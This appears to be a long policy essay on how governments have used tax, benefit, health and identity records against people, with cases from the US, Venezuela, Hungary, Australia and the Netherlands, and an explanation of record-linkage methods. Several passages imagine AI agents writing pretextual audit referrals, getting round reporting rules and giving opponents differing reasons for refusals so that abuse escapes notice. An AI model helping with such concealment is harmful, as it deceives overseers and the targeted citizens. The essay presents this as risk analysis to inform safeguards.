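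Section 7217, which Congress added in 1998, bars the president, the vice president, their staff and most cabinet members from asking any IRS officer or employee, directly or indirectly, to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. An employee who receives such a request must report it to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the IRS. Failing to report it is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, so an official in Walters's position could no longer legally stay quiet.

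Section 7217 would clearly have covered Dean's list. It would probably not have covered Kennedy's remark or Nixon's general concern about activists, since neither asked for an audit of a particular taxpayer. The law also exempts the attorney general, which became important in 2026 after Trump sued the IRS for $10 billion over a contractor's leak of his tax returns. In May, Public Citizen's *Letter re 26 U.S.C. § 7217* (2026) warned that a settlement ending audits of Trump would violate the law even if the request came through the Justice Department, because the law also bans indirect requests. *Judge declines action on 'weaponization' fund while warning DOJ* (Tillman, 2026) reports that the government agreed to a settlement barring audits of past filings by Trump, his family and his businesses.

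A federal judge voided the deal in July and ruled that Trump had filed the lawsuit for an improper purpose (The News International, *Trump's $1.8bn IRS settlement overturned by US judge*, 2026). Trump appealed (Bramwell, *Trump Appeals Ruling Against His IRS Audit Immunity Deal*, 2026). Exempting allies from audits is also selective enforcement, but it has no obvious victim who can complain. This case came to light because the parties had to go through a court.

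### The 2013 dispute over Tea Party applications

Selective enforcement is much harder to judge when nobody has recorded a political order. From 2010, IRS staff in Cincinnati selected applications for tax-exempt status for extra review if they contained names associated with conservative groups, such as "Tea Party", "Patriots" and "9/12". The staff had a legitimate reason to ask about campaigning, because these groups may take part in election campaigns only to a limited extent. But a group's name is weak evidence of how much campaigning it does.

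In May 2013, the inspector general for tax administration reported that the IRS had used inappropriate criteria for more than 18 months to select applications for tax-exempt status for extra review. Of the 296 applications the auditors examined, all of which staff had set aside as potentially political, the IRS had approved 108 by December 2012, applicants had withdrawn 28, and 160 were still open, some after more than three years. The IRS had also asked many groups for information it did not need, including the names of donors. The auditors blamed ineffective management. IRS officials told them that nobody outside the agency had influenced the criteria.

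In 2017, the inspector general examined 17 other criteria that the IRS had used between 2004 and 2013. Several pointed to left-leaning groups, including the words "Progressive" and "Occupy" and a category for successors of ACORN, a community organising network. Some of those groups had also faced long delays and unnecessary questions.

The 2013 report is good evidence that the IRS selected groups by political labels and that the selection harmed them. It does not show that anyone meant to help the Democrats, since overworked staff looking for a shortcut might have picked the same words. The 2017 report makes it less likely that the IRS singled out only conservatives, but it does not show that the agency treated both sides equally, because neither audit compared the shares of left-leaning and right-leaning applicants that the IRS set aside, or how long similar groups waited.

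Other evidence on intent points in the same direction but is not conclusive. The Justice Department found mismanagement but no evidence of a political motive, and closed its criminal investigation in 2015. In 2017 the IRS apologised to conservative groups that had sued it. The motive made little practical difference to groups that waited for an answer throughout an election campaign.

### Tax records and immigration enforcement

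The largest recent test of Section 6103 came after April 2025, when the IRS agreed to give Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) taxpayers' addresses for criminal investigations. Several IRS officials quit over the agreement, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Violated Privacy Law in ICE Data Sharing, Judge Confirms* (2026). That summer, ICE asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. The IRS disclosed 47,289 of them, about one in 27.

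The law requires such a request to include the taxpayer's name and address, so even an agency seeking an address must already know something about the person it is investigating. But the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) reports that for 42,695 of the records, the IRS matched the name and taxpayer number that ICE supplied against its own files and never compared the addresses. The address field only had to contain a five- or nine-digit number as a stand-in for a ZIP code. Thomson Reuters' *Members of Congress tell court IRS unlawfully gave ICE bulk addresses* reports a judge's observation that "Don't Care 12345" would have passed. Some of ICE's entries read "Unknown Address". The IRS later estimated that fewer than 5% of the disclosures were based on incomplete or insufficient addresses.

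The law also limits disclosure to officials who are "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation. A government lawyer told the court that a single ICE employee had received all of the roughly 47,000 responses.

The government mainly argued that section 6103 allows the IRS to disclose addresses for criminal investigations and sets no limit on how many an agency may request. In February 2026, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, largely accepted this argument and declined to block the agreement itself. The government also argued that an officer could be personally engaged in an investigation that begins with a broad look at the data, that the court orders hindered law enforcement, and that the groups suing had no standing. At a hearing about the matching procedure, the government's lawyer called the faulty disclosures an error, not the policy, but accepted that they had not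 complied with section 6103, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Execution Questioned by Appeals Court*.

On 8 September 2026, another panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld an order blocking the procedure. It held that the procedure was likely unlawful because it did not require a real address or limit who received the data. The ruling is preliminary and does not conflict with the February decision, which considered only the written agreement. The panel dismissed the complaint about law enforcement as "a gripe with Congress, not the court" (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). Congress could still make mass sharing lawful by amending section 6103.

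By then ICE had held the addresses for about a year. In February 2026, a court in Massachusetts had barred it from using them, and the government appealed. At an October hearing, the appeal judges suggested the government's reading of the law could let it target nearly anyone's returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

Automation can weaken a legal safeguard without anyone repealing it. Here, an IRS employee who read a request for someone at "Unknown Address" would have had an obvious reason to reject it, but the software checked only that the field contained the right number of digits. None of this shows that the government chose people for their political views.

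### Choosing the person before the offence

The Special Service Staff chose its targets first and then looked for offences, but it managed to check only about half the names on its list. AI agents could check every name on such a list, and do so more thoroughly. Suppose a tax return has 30 entries and each has a 3% chance of looking questionable to a determined reader. The chance of finding at least one questionable entry is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. Over three years of returns, it is about 94%. A faction could therefore find a plausible ground for auditing almost anyone, even someone who had paid the right amount.

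The file from such an audit would look normal because it would begin with a doubtful deduction, as it would after a routine check of all returns. The auditor in San Francisco could tell that something was wrong because the referral discussed Communists instead of tax. An AI agent could write a referral that mentioned only the deduction. Unless the agency recorded the original search, nobody reading the file could tell that someone had chosen the taxpayer first and then looked for a deduction to question.

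Section 7217 may also work less well if AI agents choose which taxpayers to audit. It bans requests to an "officer or employee" of the IRS and relies on that person to report them. A president's aide who instructed an AI agent directly might not be making a request to any employee. A court could well treat the instruction as an indirect request to whoever runs the system, but only if someone discovered it.

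The main reply is that a selection model is easier to test than a team of auditors. As with benefit claims, an inspector can rerun a case with one detail changed and compare the scores of different groups across thousands of returns. Researchers have already found serious bias in IRS audits by comparing groups. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Hadi Elzayn and colleagues estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it does not record race. They traced much of the gap to how the agency selected people who claimed a tax credit for low-paid workers, and showed that a different selection goal would shrink the gap. The IRS acknowledged the disparity and said it would change its methods.

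This reply is strong against bias in the model itself, deliberate or not, but weaker against a faction that leaves the model alone and adds names by another route, as the Special Service Staff did. To catch that, inspectors would have to compare all audits, including those that began with a tip or a referral. They could also check whether audits of the government's opponents recover less tax than others, which would suggest that auditors had accepted weaker grounds for opening them. But if AI had been used to search the opponents' returns thoroughly enough to find real mistakes, those audits might recover as much as others.

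Testing for political bias also requires knowing people's politics, which tax returns do not show. Inspectors would need to match taxpayers with party registrations or donor lists. A faction looking for opponents to audit would need the same matched data, so an agency that allowed the test would have to keep that data away from the people who choose audits.

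## Benefits and health care: provision that depends on loyalty

Conditional provision means making a benefit or service depend, openly or not, on political loyalty. A faction that does this needs some sign of which side each person is on. By 2004, Venezuela had a computer program that provided such a sign for every registered voter.

### Conditional provision and ordinary vote-seeking

Governments spend money to win votes. A pension rise before an election is ordinary vote-seeking if every pensioner gets it, including those who campaign for the opposition. It becomes conditional provision if pensioners who join an opposition march lose the rise, or believe they will.

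Before Hungary's April 2022 election, the government gave money to selected groups without conditions. *Subsidies and Backsliding* (Reiff, Szabó and Pepinsky, 2023) studies how this affected support for Fidesz, the ruling party. A doctoral thesis by Szabo finds that pre-election transfers worked mainly by making people who might have opposed the government less likely to vote. Such spending may be unfair to other parties, but recipients keep the money even if they vote for the opposition.

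It is harder to tell whether aid depends on loyalty when a government gives another reason for withholding it. In January 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services froze family-aid funds for five states, all led by Democrats, citing concerns about fraud. The states sued, and a court temporarily blocked the freeze within a day. California's Attorney General called the fraud claims unsupported. The states' politics are grounds to suspect a political motive, but they don't prove one. As with tax audits, the test is how the department treated similar cases elsewhere.

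### Watching loyalty under a secret ballot

A secret ballot hides the best evidence of loyalty, so a faction has to rely on other evidence, such as who signed a petition, who turned out to vote, or what the neighbours say. During a campaign to remove Venezuela's president, a billboard in Caracas read "Your Vote is Secret, Your Signature is Not."

A faction may also benefit if people merely suspect that it can see their votes. *Does Vote Buying Undermine Confidence in Ballot Secrecy* describes an experiment in Mexico where researchers told people about an imaginary election and asked how confident they were that their vote would stay secret. People whose scenario included a party broker offering them a bribe were significantly more likely to doubt that their vote would stay secret. The experiment did not test whether these doubts change how people vote.

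### Venezuela's petition lists

From late 2002, opponents of President Hugo Chávez organised three petitions against him, and more than 4.7 million people signed at least one. The first two failed. People signed the third at official stations over four days in late 2003, and it forced a recall vote in August 2004, which Chávez won with over 59%.

Signers had to give their names and identity card numbers. A pro-government legislator, Luis Tascón, posted the lists online, saying citizens could then check whether the opposition had forged their signatures. Chávez warned on national television that signers' names would be "registered for history".

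In early 2004, the signatures on the recall petition went into a simple program called Maisanta, which covered all 12.4 million registered voters. A user who typed in a voter's identity card number could see whether that voter had signed, along with their address, date of birth and participation in several social programmes. Whoever built it must therefore have had access to benefit records as well as the electoral roll. After the recall vote, copies spread throughout the public sector.

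Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues (2009), in *The Price of Political Opposition*, used Maisanta to measure what happened to the signers. They matched voters to respondents in the national household survey by district, sex and date of birth, which together identify most people uniquely. This gave them a sample of about 146,000 people surveyed between 1997 and 2006. They compared the jobs and earnings of signers with those of non-signers, before and after the program spread.

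The gap between the two groups was stable until 2004. In 2005 and 2006, signers' earnings fell by about 5% relative to everyone else's, and the share of them in work fell by 1.5 percentage points. The fall in employment is 1.3 points in the published article (Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues, 2011). The earnings result is firmer, because the 2009 paper's margin of error for employment ranges from almost zero to nearly 3 points.

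The best evidence that Maisanta mattered is that earnings fell by about 8 or 9% for signers of the recall petition but did not fall for people who had signed only the earlier petitions. Their names had been online too, but Maisanta did not mark them as signers, so officials seem to have punished the people who were easiest to look up.

The researchers found no significant fall in earnings among people who had signed nothing but worked in the same kinds of occupation and industry, which suggests that signers' losses were not simply due to working in jobs that did badly after 2004. Signers also became less likely to work for the state, by 1.7 percentage points, or about a tenth of public employment. More of them worked in informal jobs, but most of that shift had already happened by 2003–04, before Maisanta circulated widely. In a separate survey in 2008, 24% of people who had changed jobs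 because of a layoff attributed the layoff to their political opinions, but the survey adds little evidence because it included only about 160 people who had changed jobs for any reason.

Hsieh and colleagues measured jobs and pay, so their results are not evidence that anyone lost food or medical care for signing. They do show that a government can measurably harm millions of ordinary people with a list and a program to search it, and a benefits office could have used the same program.

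### The homeland card

Venezuela's government introduced an electronic "homeland card" in 2016, according to the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Venezuela*. Penfold (2018) describes in *Food, Technology, and Authoritarianism in Venezuela's Elections* how the card linked to records of the holder's housing, health services, cash transfers and public employment. People also used the card to get subsidised food boxes during severe shortages.

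At Venezuela's regional elections in October 2017, stations called "red points" stood next to polling places and renewed people's cards. Some voters said that staff kept their cards until they had voted. By late afternoon, the organisers could see who had not renewed and contact them. The Miami Herald reported that the ruling party ran similar booths at the 2018 presidential election. OAS's *Preliminary Report on the Venezuelan Migrant and Refugee Crisis in the Region* records that President Nicolás Maduro announced a plan to reward people who registered their cards at the booths after voting.

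These accounts are good evidence that the government tied the card to turnout. It is less clear that the card changed the results, and a scan cannot show how someone voted. Penfold thinks the card helped the government win but acknowledges that nobody could confirm the reports of pressure across the whole country. In the polls Penfold cites, 63% of people registered for the food programme said they had voted in 2017, barely more than the official turnout of about 61%. Among the registered people who voted, 60% backed the government, compared with 54% of all voters. Poorer Venezuelans relied more on the boxes and were already more likely to support the government, which could explain much of that gap.

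*Freedom of Choice Starts at the Stomach* (Caracas Chronicles, 2021) reports that only 38% of households received a food box every month in 2020. One Caracas resident blamed politics for the missed deliveries, but a government short of money might have missed them anyway.

A later study, *How Clientelism Works* (Rodriguez 2023), suggests that the government used food to win people over as well as to reward supporters. It compared the states of Barinas, which held a special election, and Apure, which did not. The election made voters in Barinas more likely to receive food packages, and the increase was larger for moderate opposition and third-party voters. A government punishing disloyalty would have done the opposite. Rodriguez, who also worked on the Maisanta study, concludes that the government was courting swing voters.

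### Local pressure in Hungary and Romania

A faction does not need a national database if local officials know the recipients personally. Mares and Young's *Conditionality & coercion* describes how mayors and other officials in Hungary and Romania offered benefits to people who would support their preferred candidates and threatened others.

Voters may be afraid to tell an interviewer about such threats. Mares and Young therefore used list experiments, in which nobody has to admit to any particular experience. Suppose half the people in a survey see four harmless statements about an election campaign and say only how many are true for them. The other half see the same four plus "someone threatened to stop my benefits". If the averages are 2.00 and 2.06, about 6% of people have probably received such a threat, but the researchers cannot tell who they are.

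Researchers surveyed 93 villages in three Hungarian counties after the 2014 election, according to ScienceBlog's *Study documents electoral corruption in Hungary*. They asked about vote buying, offers of public benefits, threats to remove benefits, and threats from employers or moneylenders. UBIE's *Dependency is the system*, an article by campaigners for a basic income, says that around 5 to 7% of respondents reported such pressure, mainly through jobs on public works schemes.

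A list experiment needs many participants to measure something this rare. If the answers in each group typically vary by about one statement, two groups of 900 people give a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so one comparison could not distinguish 6% from zero. Researchers can reduce the error by combining several lists. The villages were also poor and rural, so the share for Hungary as a whole was probably lower.

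Mares and Young's account suggests that a faction may coerce its own voters most. Officials can frighten an opponent into voting, but the opponent can still vote against them in secret. Threatening a supporter who would otherwise stay at home is safer, because getting that person to the polls usually adds a vote. Officials therefore give supporters long-term benefits and threaten to withdraw them at election time.

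Private employers can apply similar pressure. *Economic Intimidation in Contemporary Elections* used list experiments in Romania and Bulgaria and found that workplace intimidation was an important part of illicit campaigning in both countries.

The Hungarian findings also support the case for central administration. A mayor who decides who gets a public works job can threaten to take it away. If a national office paid everyone who met fixed criteria, the mayor could not make that threat. Local officials carried out the abuse in this case, so replacing their judgement with software might protect recipients, as long as nobody at the centre could misuse the software.

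### Robodebt: unlawful debts without a political plan

Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed hundreds of thousands of benefit recipients, but there is no sign that anyone meant it to keep a faction in power. Its purpose was to recover overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the official inquiry.

The scheme's central mistake was income averaging. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's income figures covered longer periods. The scheme divided that income evenly across the fortnights in each period.

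Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights. They correctly reported no income while claiming. Averaging their income over the year would give them A$1,000 in every fortnight. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200, they would seem to have been entitled to only A$100 a fortnight. The scheme would demand back A$400 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,200, although they owed nothing.

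Australia's robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That averages around A$4,000 each. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Recipients had to disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Some could not reply because they were ill, disabled or distressed.

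Several people had warned that the scheme was unlawful. In 2014, before it began, government lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with social security law, but the proposal that went to cabinet left out this advice. The inquiry heard that officials later ignored serious questions and advice about the scheme's legality. Staff who objected could tell their managers, but the managers were under pressure to deliver the savings ministers expected.

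Outside checks were also too weak. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging, but the scheme continued. A tribunal decision cancelled one person's debt without binding the department in other cases. The department did not appeal, so the question took years to reach a court. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government settled a class action the following year. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government also reduced to zero every debt based on averaging.

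Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme, survived for more than four years in a democracy with working courts, which a faction would find encouraging. But its victims could unite in a class action because the same formula had harmed them all. A scheme that gave each victim a different reason for its decision would have been harder to challenge this way.

### What medical claims reveal

When a clinic asks an insurer to pay for treatment, its claim usually names the patient and states the date, place, diagnosis and procedure. A single claim may reveal a pregnancy, an HIV test or treatment for addiction. A series of claims can also show where someone will be. A patient who has kidney dialysis at the same clinic every Monday, Wednesday and Friday morning will almost certainly be there next Monday.

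A faction could use such records to embarrass an opponent or find someone in hiding. Even people it never targets may avoid treatment if they think the government will read their files. However, an insurer cannot pay the right amount without most of these details, and investigators need them to find clinics that bill for treatment they never gave.

### The dispute over Medicaid records

US states run Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, with federal money. In June 2025, two advisers to the US health secretary ordered the programme's federal office, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), to give immigration authorities records on millions of people. CMS officials objected but lost, and had 54 minutes to comply, according to Associated Press reporting summarised by the journalist Cox.

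In July, CMS signed an agreement to give ICE access to databases covering more than 78 million people, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. A group of states had already sued. State officials told the court that immigrants were leaving Medicaid and avoiding care out of fear. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria blocked the sharing because the agencies had reversed a long-standing policy without properly explaining why. He noted, however, that sharing such data was not always unlawful.

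The agencies then wrote an explanation, and on 29 December the judge allowed part of the plan. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) lets CMS share the immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number of people in the country unlawfully. The judge relied on a law requiring federal agencies to tell immigration authorities, on request, what they know about foreigners' identity and location. The order bars CMS from sharing the 22 suing states' data on citizens or permanent residents, or anyone's health records. If CMS cannot separate the permitted data from the rest, it may not share any of it.

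CMS broke these limits within weeks. In January 2026 it sent ICE a dataset on millions of people that included more than the court had allowed. In March the states asked the judge to enforce the order, and on 30 April the government agreed to temporarily stop using their data (Adlin, 2026, *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight*). *ICE shares Medicaid data with Palantir after court limits* (Bennett, 2026) reports that the court also ordered ICE to delete the data it should not have received.

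By then ICE had passed the data to Palantir, a data analysis company whose ELITE app shows immigration agents the addresses of people they may deport. Court filings revealed the transfer in July, and Palantir said that the dataset had since been purged, according to NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*. The Justice Department also admitted that CMS had accidentally sent ICE the same dataset again. A court that orders an agency to delete data has to rely on that agency to say who else received a copy.

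On 3 September 2026, Chhabria ruled that ICE may not have the Medicaid data of immigrants with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He was sceptical about sharing data on people with temporary permission to stay. He was less sure how the order should apply to people who came to the US as children and are protected from deportation, and told both sides to agree on its scope, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*. The limits protect only the 22 states that sued. The same month, a New York judge refused to block a wider plan to share aid recipients' information with other agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department. Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* reports that the charities that sued had not shown irreparable harm.

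In the Medicaid dispute, as with the tax addresses that ICE received, the government's purpose was immigration enforcement, and nothing suggests that it selected people by their politics. But people had given their details to get medical care, and the government used those details for another purpose. A faction could use such details in the same way to find its opponents.

### What AI could add

Maisanta could identify only opponents who had signed a petition. A government could use AI to guess everyone else's loyalties from their posts, donations, union membership and neighbourhood, but the guesses would often be wrong. Suppose 30% of a million benefit recipients oppose the government, and a model correctly classifies 80% of opponents and 80% of everyone else. It would flag 380,000 people as opponents, but 140,000 of them, more than a third, would not oppose the government.

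A faction that only wanted to hurt its opponents might accept those errors, but a faction could not easily use the guesses to change anyone's behaviour. The homeland card put pressure on people because they knew they could keep it by turning up to vote. Someone who loses their food because of a guess based on their age and street gains nothing by becoming more loyal. AI would be more useful for conditional provision if it tracked things people can change, such as what they post or which meetings they attend.

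AI agents could also write the refusals, citing a different gap in each opponent's file, such as an unsigned form or an old proof of address. Unlike Robodebt's victims, these people might never realise they had anything in common.

The cases above involved much simpler technology than AI. Maisanta looked up names in a database, the red points scanned cards, and Robodebt divided one number by another. They are evidence that governments can punish opponents, track turnout and make unlawful demands on a large scale, but not that any government has used AI to infer loyalty or invent reasons for refusing benefits.

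## Linking records held by separate agencies

The tax and Medicaid disputes both arose because one agency wanted records that another had collected. To use such records, an agency usually has to match entries about the same person in different databases, which is called record linkage. A tax file shows a person's income, a medical claim shows their illness, and in many states a voter roll shows their party. A faction that wanted to identify its opponents and find ways to pressure them would need to link these records.

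### How record linkage works

Linkage is simplest when both databases hold a shared identifier, such as the US Social Security number. Software looks up the number in each and joins the two entries. But clerks mistype numbers, and many databases hold only the last four digits or no number at all. Agencies then match approximately, usually in four steps:

1. Software puts both databases into the same format, so that "O'Brien" and "OBRIEN" agree.
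2. It selects the pairs worth comparing, such as people born in the same year. Comparing each of 8 million voters with each of 300 million Social Security records would take 2.4 quadrillion comparisons.
3. It compares the fields in each pair and gives the pair a score.
4. It links pairs that score above one threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and sends the rest to a person.

The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out the standard scoring method in 1969. For each field, it divides how often two records of the same person match by how often records of two different people match by chance. Suppose one entry in a file of a million belongs to a particular voter. Records of the same person show the same birth date 95% of the time, allowing for typing errors, while about one in 27,000 random pairs of people share a birth date, if birth dates are spread evenly over 75 years. A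 match on birth date therefore multiplies the odds that the records belong to the same person by about 26,000, and a match on sex roughly doubles them. If one person in 100 has the voter's surname, a match on surname multiplies the odds by 95. Together, the three matches raise the odds from one in a million to about 5 to 1, an 83% chance that the records belong to the same person. If only one person in 10,000 had the surname, the chance would be 99.8%.

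A false match combines two people's records, and a missed match leaves one person's records separate. Even a correct match can mislead if a record is out of date. A statistician can allow for a few such errors in a total, but an official who acts on every match can harm someone each time one is wrong.

Data consolidation goes further than a single match by making separate agencies' records searchable through one query, copying them into one place, or putting them under one controller. A shared query is the easiest of these to undo because each agency keeps its own records and can stop answering queries, whereas nobody can be sure of recovering a copy after an agency has handed it over.

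### Purpose limitation and the Dutch population register

Purpose limitation requires an agency to get new legal authority before using data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. It would stop a health office from giving patients' addresses to the police merely because the police find them useful. The rule protects people against later governments as well as the one that collected the data.

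Records kept for ordinary administration can later be used for persecution, as happened in the Netherlands. Before the Second World War, Dutch municipalities kept an administrative card on every resident that included their religion. After Germany invaded in 1940, Jacob Lentz, the Dutch official in charge of the registers, designed an identity card that was very hard to forge. In January 1941 the occupiers ordered Jews to register, and about 160,000 people did, including some of partly Jewish descent. Officials used the records to help organise deportations. The Germans murdered about three-quarters of the country's roughly 140,000 Jews.

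Resistance fighters set fire to the Amsterdam register in March 1943, but destroyed only about 15% of its cards. A year later, British aircraft bombed a building in The Hague that held duplicate identity card records, because officials could expose a forged card by comparing it with the duplicate record.

It is uncertain how much the register added to the death toll. About a quarter of the Jews in France died, but the occupations of France and the Netherlands differed in many ways, and survival rates varied widely between Dutch towns that kept the same kind of cards. But the register clearly made people easier to find, and the occupiers did not have to build it.

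### The German census judgment of 1983

West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave purpose limitation constitutional force. A 1982 law ordered a census for the following year. It let local authorities use the answers to correct their resident registers and let officials pass some answers to other agencies. After widespread protests, the court suspended the census. In December 1983 it upheld most of the questions but struck down these further uses.

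The court derived a right to "informational self-determination" from the constitution's protection of human dignity and personal freedom. Under this right, people should generally decide who may learn and use their personal data. The court reasoned that no data are trivial once they can be processed automatically, because harmless facts can become revealing when combined. It also thought that people who expect the state to record their attendance at a meeting may stay away. It required any law limiting the right to serve an overriding public interest and state precisely what the data are for. Parliament rewrote the census law, and the census went ahead in 1987.

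### The US Privacy Act and computer-matching rules

The United States has no comparable constitutional rule, so its limits on linkage depend mainly on statutes. In the 1960s, officials proposed a national data centre that would combine agencies' records, probably by Social Security number. Public anger at this idea led to the Privacy Act of 1974, as the federal judge Sooknanan (2026) describes in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*.

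The US Privacy Act of 1974 bars an agency from disclosing a person's record, even to another agency, without that person's consent unless an exception applies. One exception covers a "routine use", meaning a use compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. An agency that sets up or changes a system of records must publish a notice describing whom the system covers, what it holds and who may use it. For a new use, the agency must notify Congress and give the public at least 30 days to comment. It must also keep records accurate enough to treat people fairly.

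In 1988, Congress required agencies to have a written agreement before disclosing records for a computer matching programme. Before cutting someone's federal benefits because of a match, an agency must also verify the information independently and let the person contest it. That protection does not cover voter registration. The law also states that nothing in it authorises a national data bank linking agencies' records, but another law could still authorise one.

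How much the act protects people depends largely on the word "compatible". If an agency can describe the original purpose broadly enough, almost any new use will count as compatible with it. Individuals can sue for damages over wilful violations, but it is disputed whether organisations can use other laws to stop a linkage in advance.

### The order against information silos

On 20 March 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*. The order directed agency heads to give officials chosen by the president full and prompt access to unclassified records, and to promote sharing and consolidating those records across agencies. Agency heads had 30 days to rescind or change internal guidance that hindered this. The order also sought "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money.

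The order applied only as far as the law allowed, so it did not repeal the Privacy Act. But it shifted the burden of justification from the person requesting another agency's data to the official refusing to share it.

### The copy of the Social Security master file

The Social Security Administration's master file, Numident, holds the information people gave when they applied for Social Security cards. It includes their names, Social Security numbers, birth dates, citizenship and parents' names. On the day of the silos order, federal judge Ellen Hollander temporarily blocked DOGE's access to the agency's personal data. The Supreme Court lifted the block on 6 June.

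Four days later, John Solly, a former DOGE employee at the agency, asked for Numident to be copied to a private area of the agency's Amazon cloud. Michigan Public's *Whistleblower says Trump officials copied millions of Social Security numbers* (2025) reports that security staff assessed the request on 16 June. They warned that unauthorised access would have a "catastrophic impact" and recommended against using real data. Michael Russo, another DOGE-affiliated official, approved the transfer anyway. In July the chief information officer, Aram Moghaddassi, who had also worked for DOGE, accepted the risk in writing, on the grounds that "the business need is higher than the security risk".

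Charles Borges, the agency's chief data officer, disclosed this in a whistleblower complaint in August 2025. He said the copy covered more than 300 million people, lacked independent monitoring and was open to former DOGE staff. Agency staff had discussed issuing new Social Security numbers to millions of people if the copy was breached. Borges resigned the same month and said the agency had forced him out.

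The Social Security Administration denied that the data was at risk. *SSA tells Senate data remains secure after whistleblower allegations tied to DOGE* (Washington Examiner, 2025) reports that the agency's commissioner, Frank Bisignano, told the Senate it had found no evidence of unauthorised access, leaks or sharing. The agency said the data sat on a secure server that staff monitored continuously and auditors checked every year.

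These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The agency did not deny that the copy existed, and Borges did not claim that outsiders had stolen it. The agency told NPR, whose report Michigan Public republished, that the server was "walled off from the internet". That is a good answer to concerns about hackers, but it does not settle whether people inside the agency could misuse the copy unnoticed. The agency did say that career officials administered the system and that its security team oversaw them.

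### The unapproved server and the "Voter Data Agreement"

In January 2026, government lawyers corrected evidence that senior Social Security officials had given in the case before Hollander. Michigan Public's *The Trump administration admits even more ways DOGE accessed sensitive personal data* (2026) describes four incidents from March 2025 in the new filing:

- On 3 March, a DOGE team member sent the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) a password-protected file with the names and addresses of about 1,000 people.
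- From 7 to 17 March, DOGE staff shared data through an outside server that the agency had not approved.
- On the morning of 24 March, a DOGE staffer searched the master file, although officials told the court that day that all access had ended.
- Also on 24 March, a DOGE staffer signed a "Voter Data Agreement" and sent it to a political advocacy group.

The group wanted to analyse state voter rolls to find fraud and "overturn election results in certain States". Emails suggested that it may have asked the DOGE team to match the rolls with Social Security data. The agency learned of the agreement only in November, during an unrelated review, according to *DOGE shared Social Security data to unauthorized server, according to court filing* (2026), from Rep. Larson's office. The agency referred two employees for possible breaches of the Hatch Act, which bars federal employees from using their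 jobs for political activity.

The agency could not open the file sent on 3 March. It also could not determine what data had gone through the server or whether that data was still there. The filing did not name the group or the elections. The agency had seen no evidence that the group received any Social Security data, but it had also taken eight months to discover the agreement.

The signed agreement shows that someone with privileged access was willing to work with a group that wanted to reverse election results. It is not evidence that anyone ran the match. A match could have helped the group challenge a lawful election result, which would be a more direct route to entrenchment than stopping a payment or opening an audit.

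In March 2026, an anonymous whistleblower alleged that a former DOGE engineer had kept copies of Numident and a file of death records, at least one of them on a thumb drive. Fowler, Joffe-Block and Bond (2026) report in *The government is investigating new claims that DOGE misused Social Security data* that the Social Security Administration, the engineer and the engineer's new employer all denied the allegation. The Washington Post, which broke the story, could not verify it. The agency's inspector general was reviewing a complaint about a former DOGE employee's possible misuse of data.

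Some DOGE staff compared voter rolls with Social Security data. Antonio Gracias, an investor working with DOGE, said publicly that "thousands" of noncitizens were on the rolls of a few states, but later told reporters that DOGE had referred 57 cases for prosecution. Michigan Public reports that Gracias's team used public voter lists, which usually lack Social Security numbers. Suppose a state's roll contains 1,000 people named Maria Lopez, and federal files contain 1,000 noncitizens with that name. About 37 pairs would share a birth date by chance, and each would look like a noncitizen on the roll. If both lists also included the last four digits of the Social Security number, the chance of even one false match would be about 1 in 270.

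### SAVE, the citizenship-checking system

DHS runs Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), a system that dates from the 1980s. Agencies used it to check whether immigrants qualified for benefits, and some states also used it to check voter rolls. Users had to enter an immigration number, which most people born in the US do not have, and could check only one person at a time.

On 25 March 2025, a separate executive order, this one about elections, told DHS to help states verify voters' citizenship. DHS and the Social Security Administration signed an agreement on 15 May and launched the new SAVE a week later. It could search Social Security records, including those of citizens by birth, and could check whole lists at once. It now works as follows, according to Sooknanan and to the government's account in Sauer, in *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District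 Court*:

1. A state uploads voters' names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers.
2. SAVE sends these details to the Social Security Administration, whose system reports whether they match a record, whether that record lists the person as a citizen, and whether the person has died.
3. If the record shows a living citizen, the search ends.
4. If it does not, and an immigration number is available, SAVE checks 16 other federal systems. An analyst reviews any case that is still unresolved.
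5. If SAVE cannot confirm citizenship, it tells the state to ask the voter for proof or to send more information.

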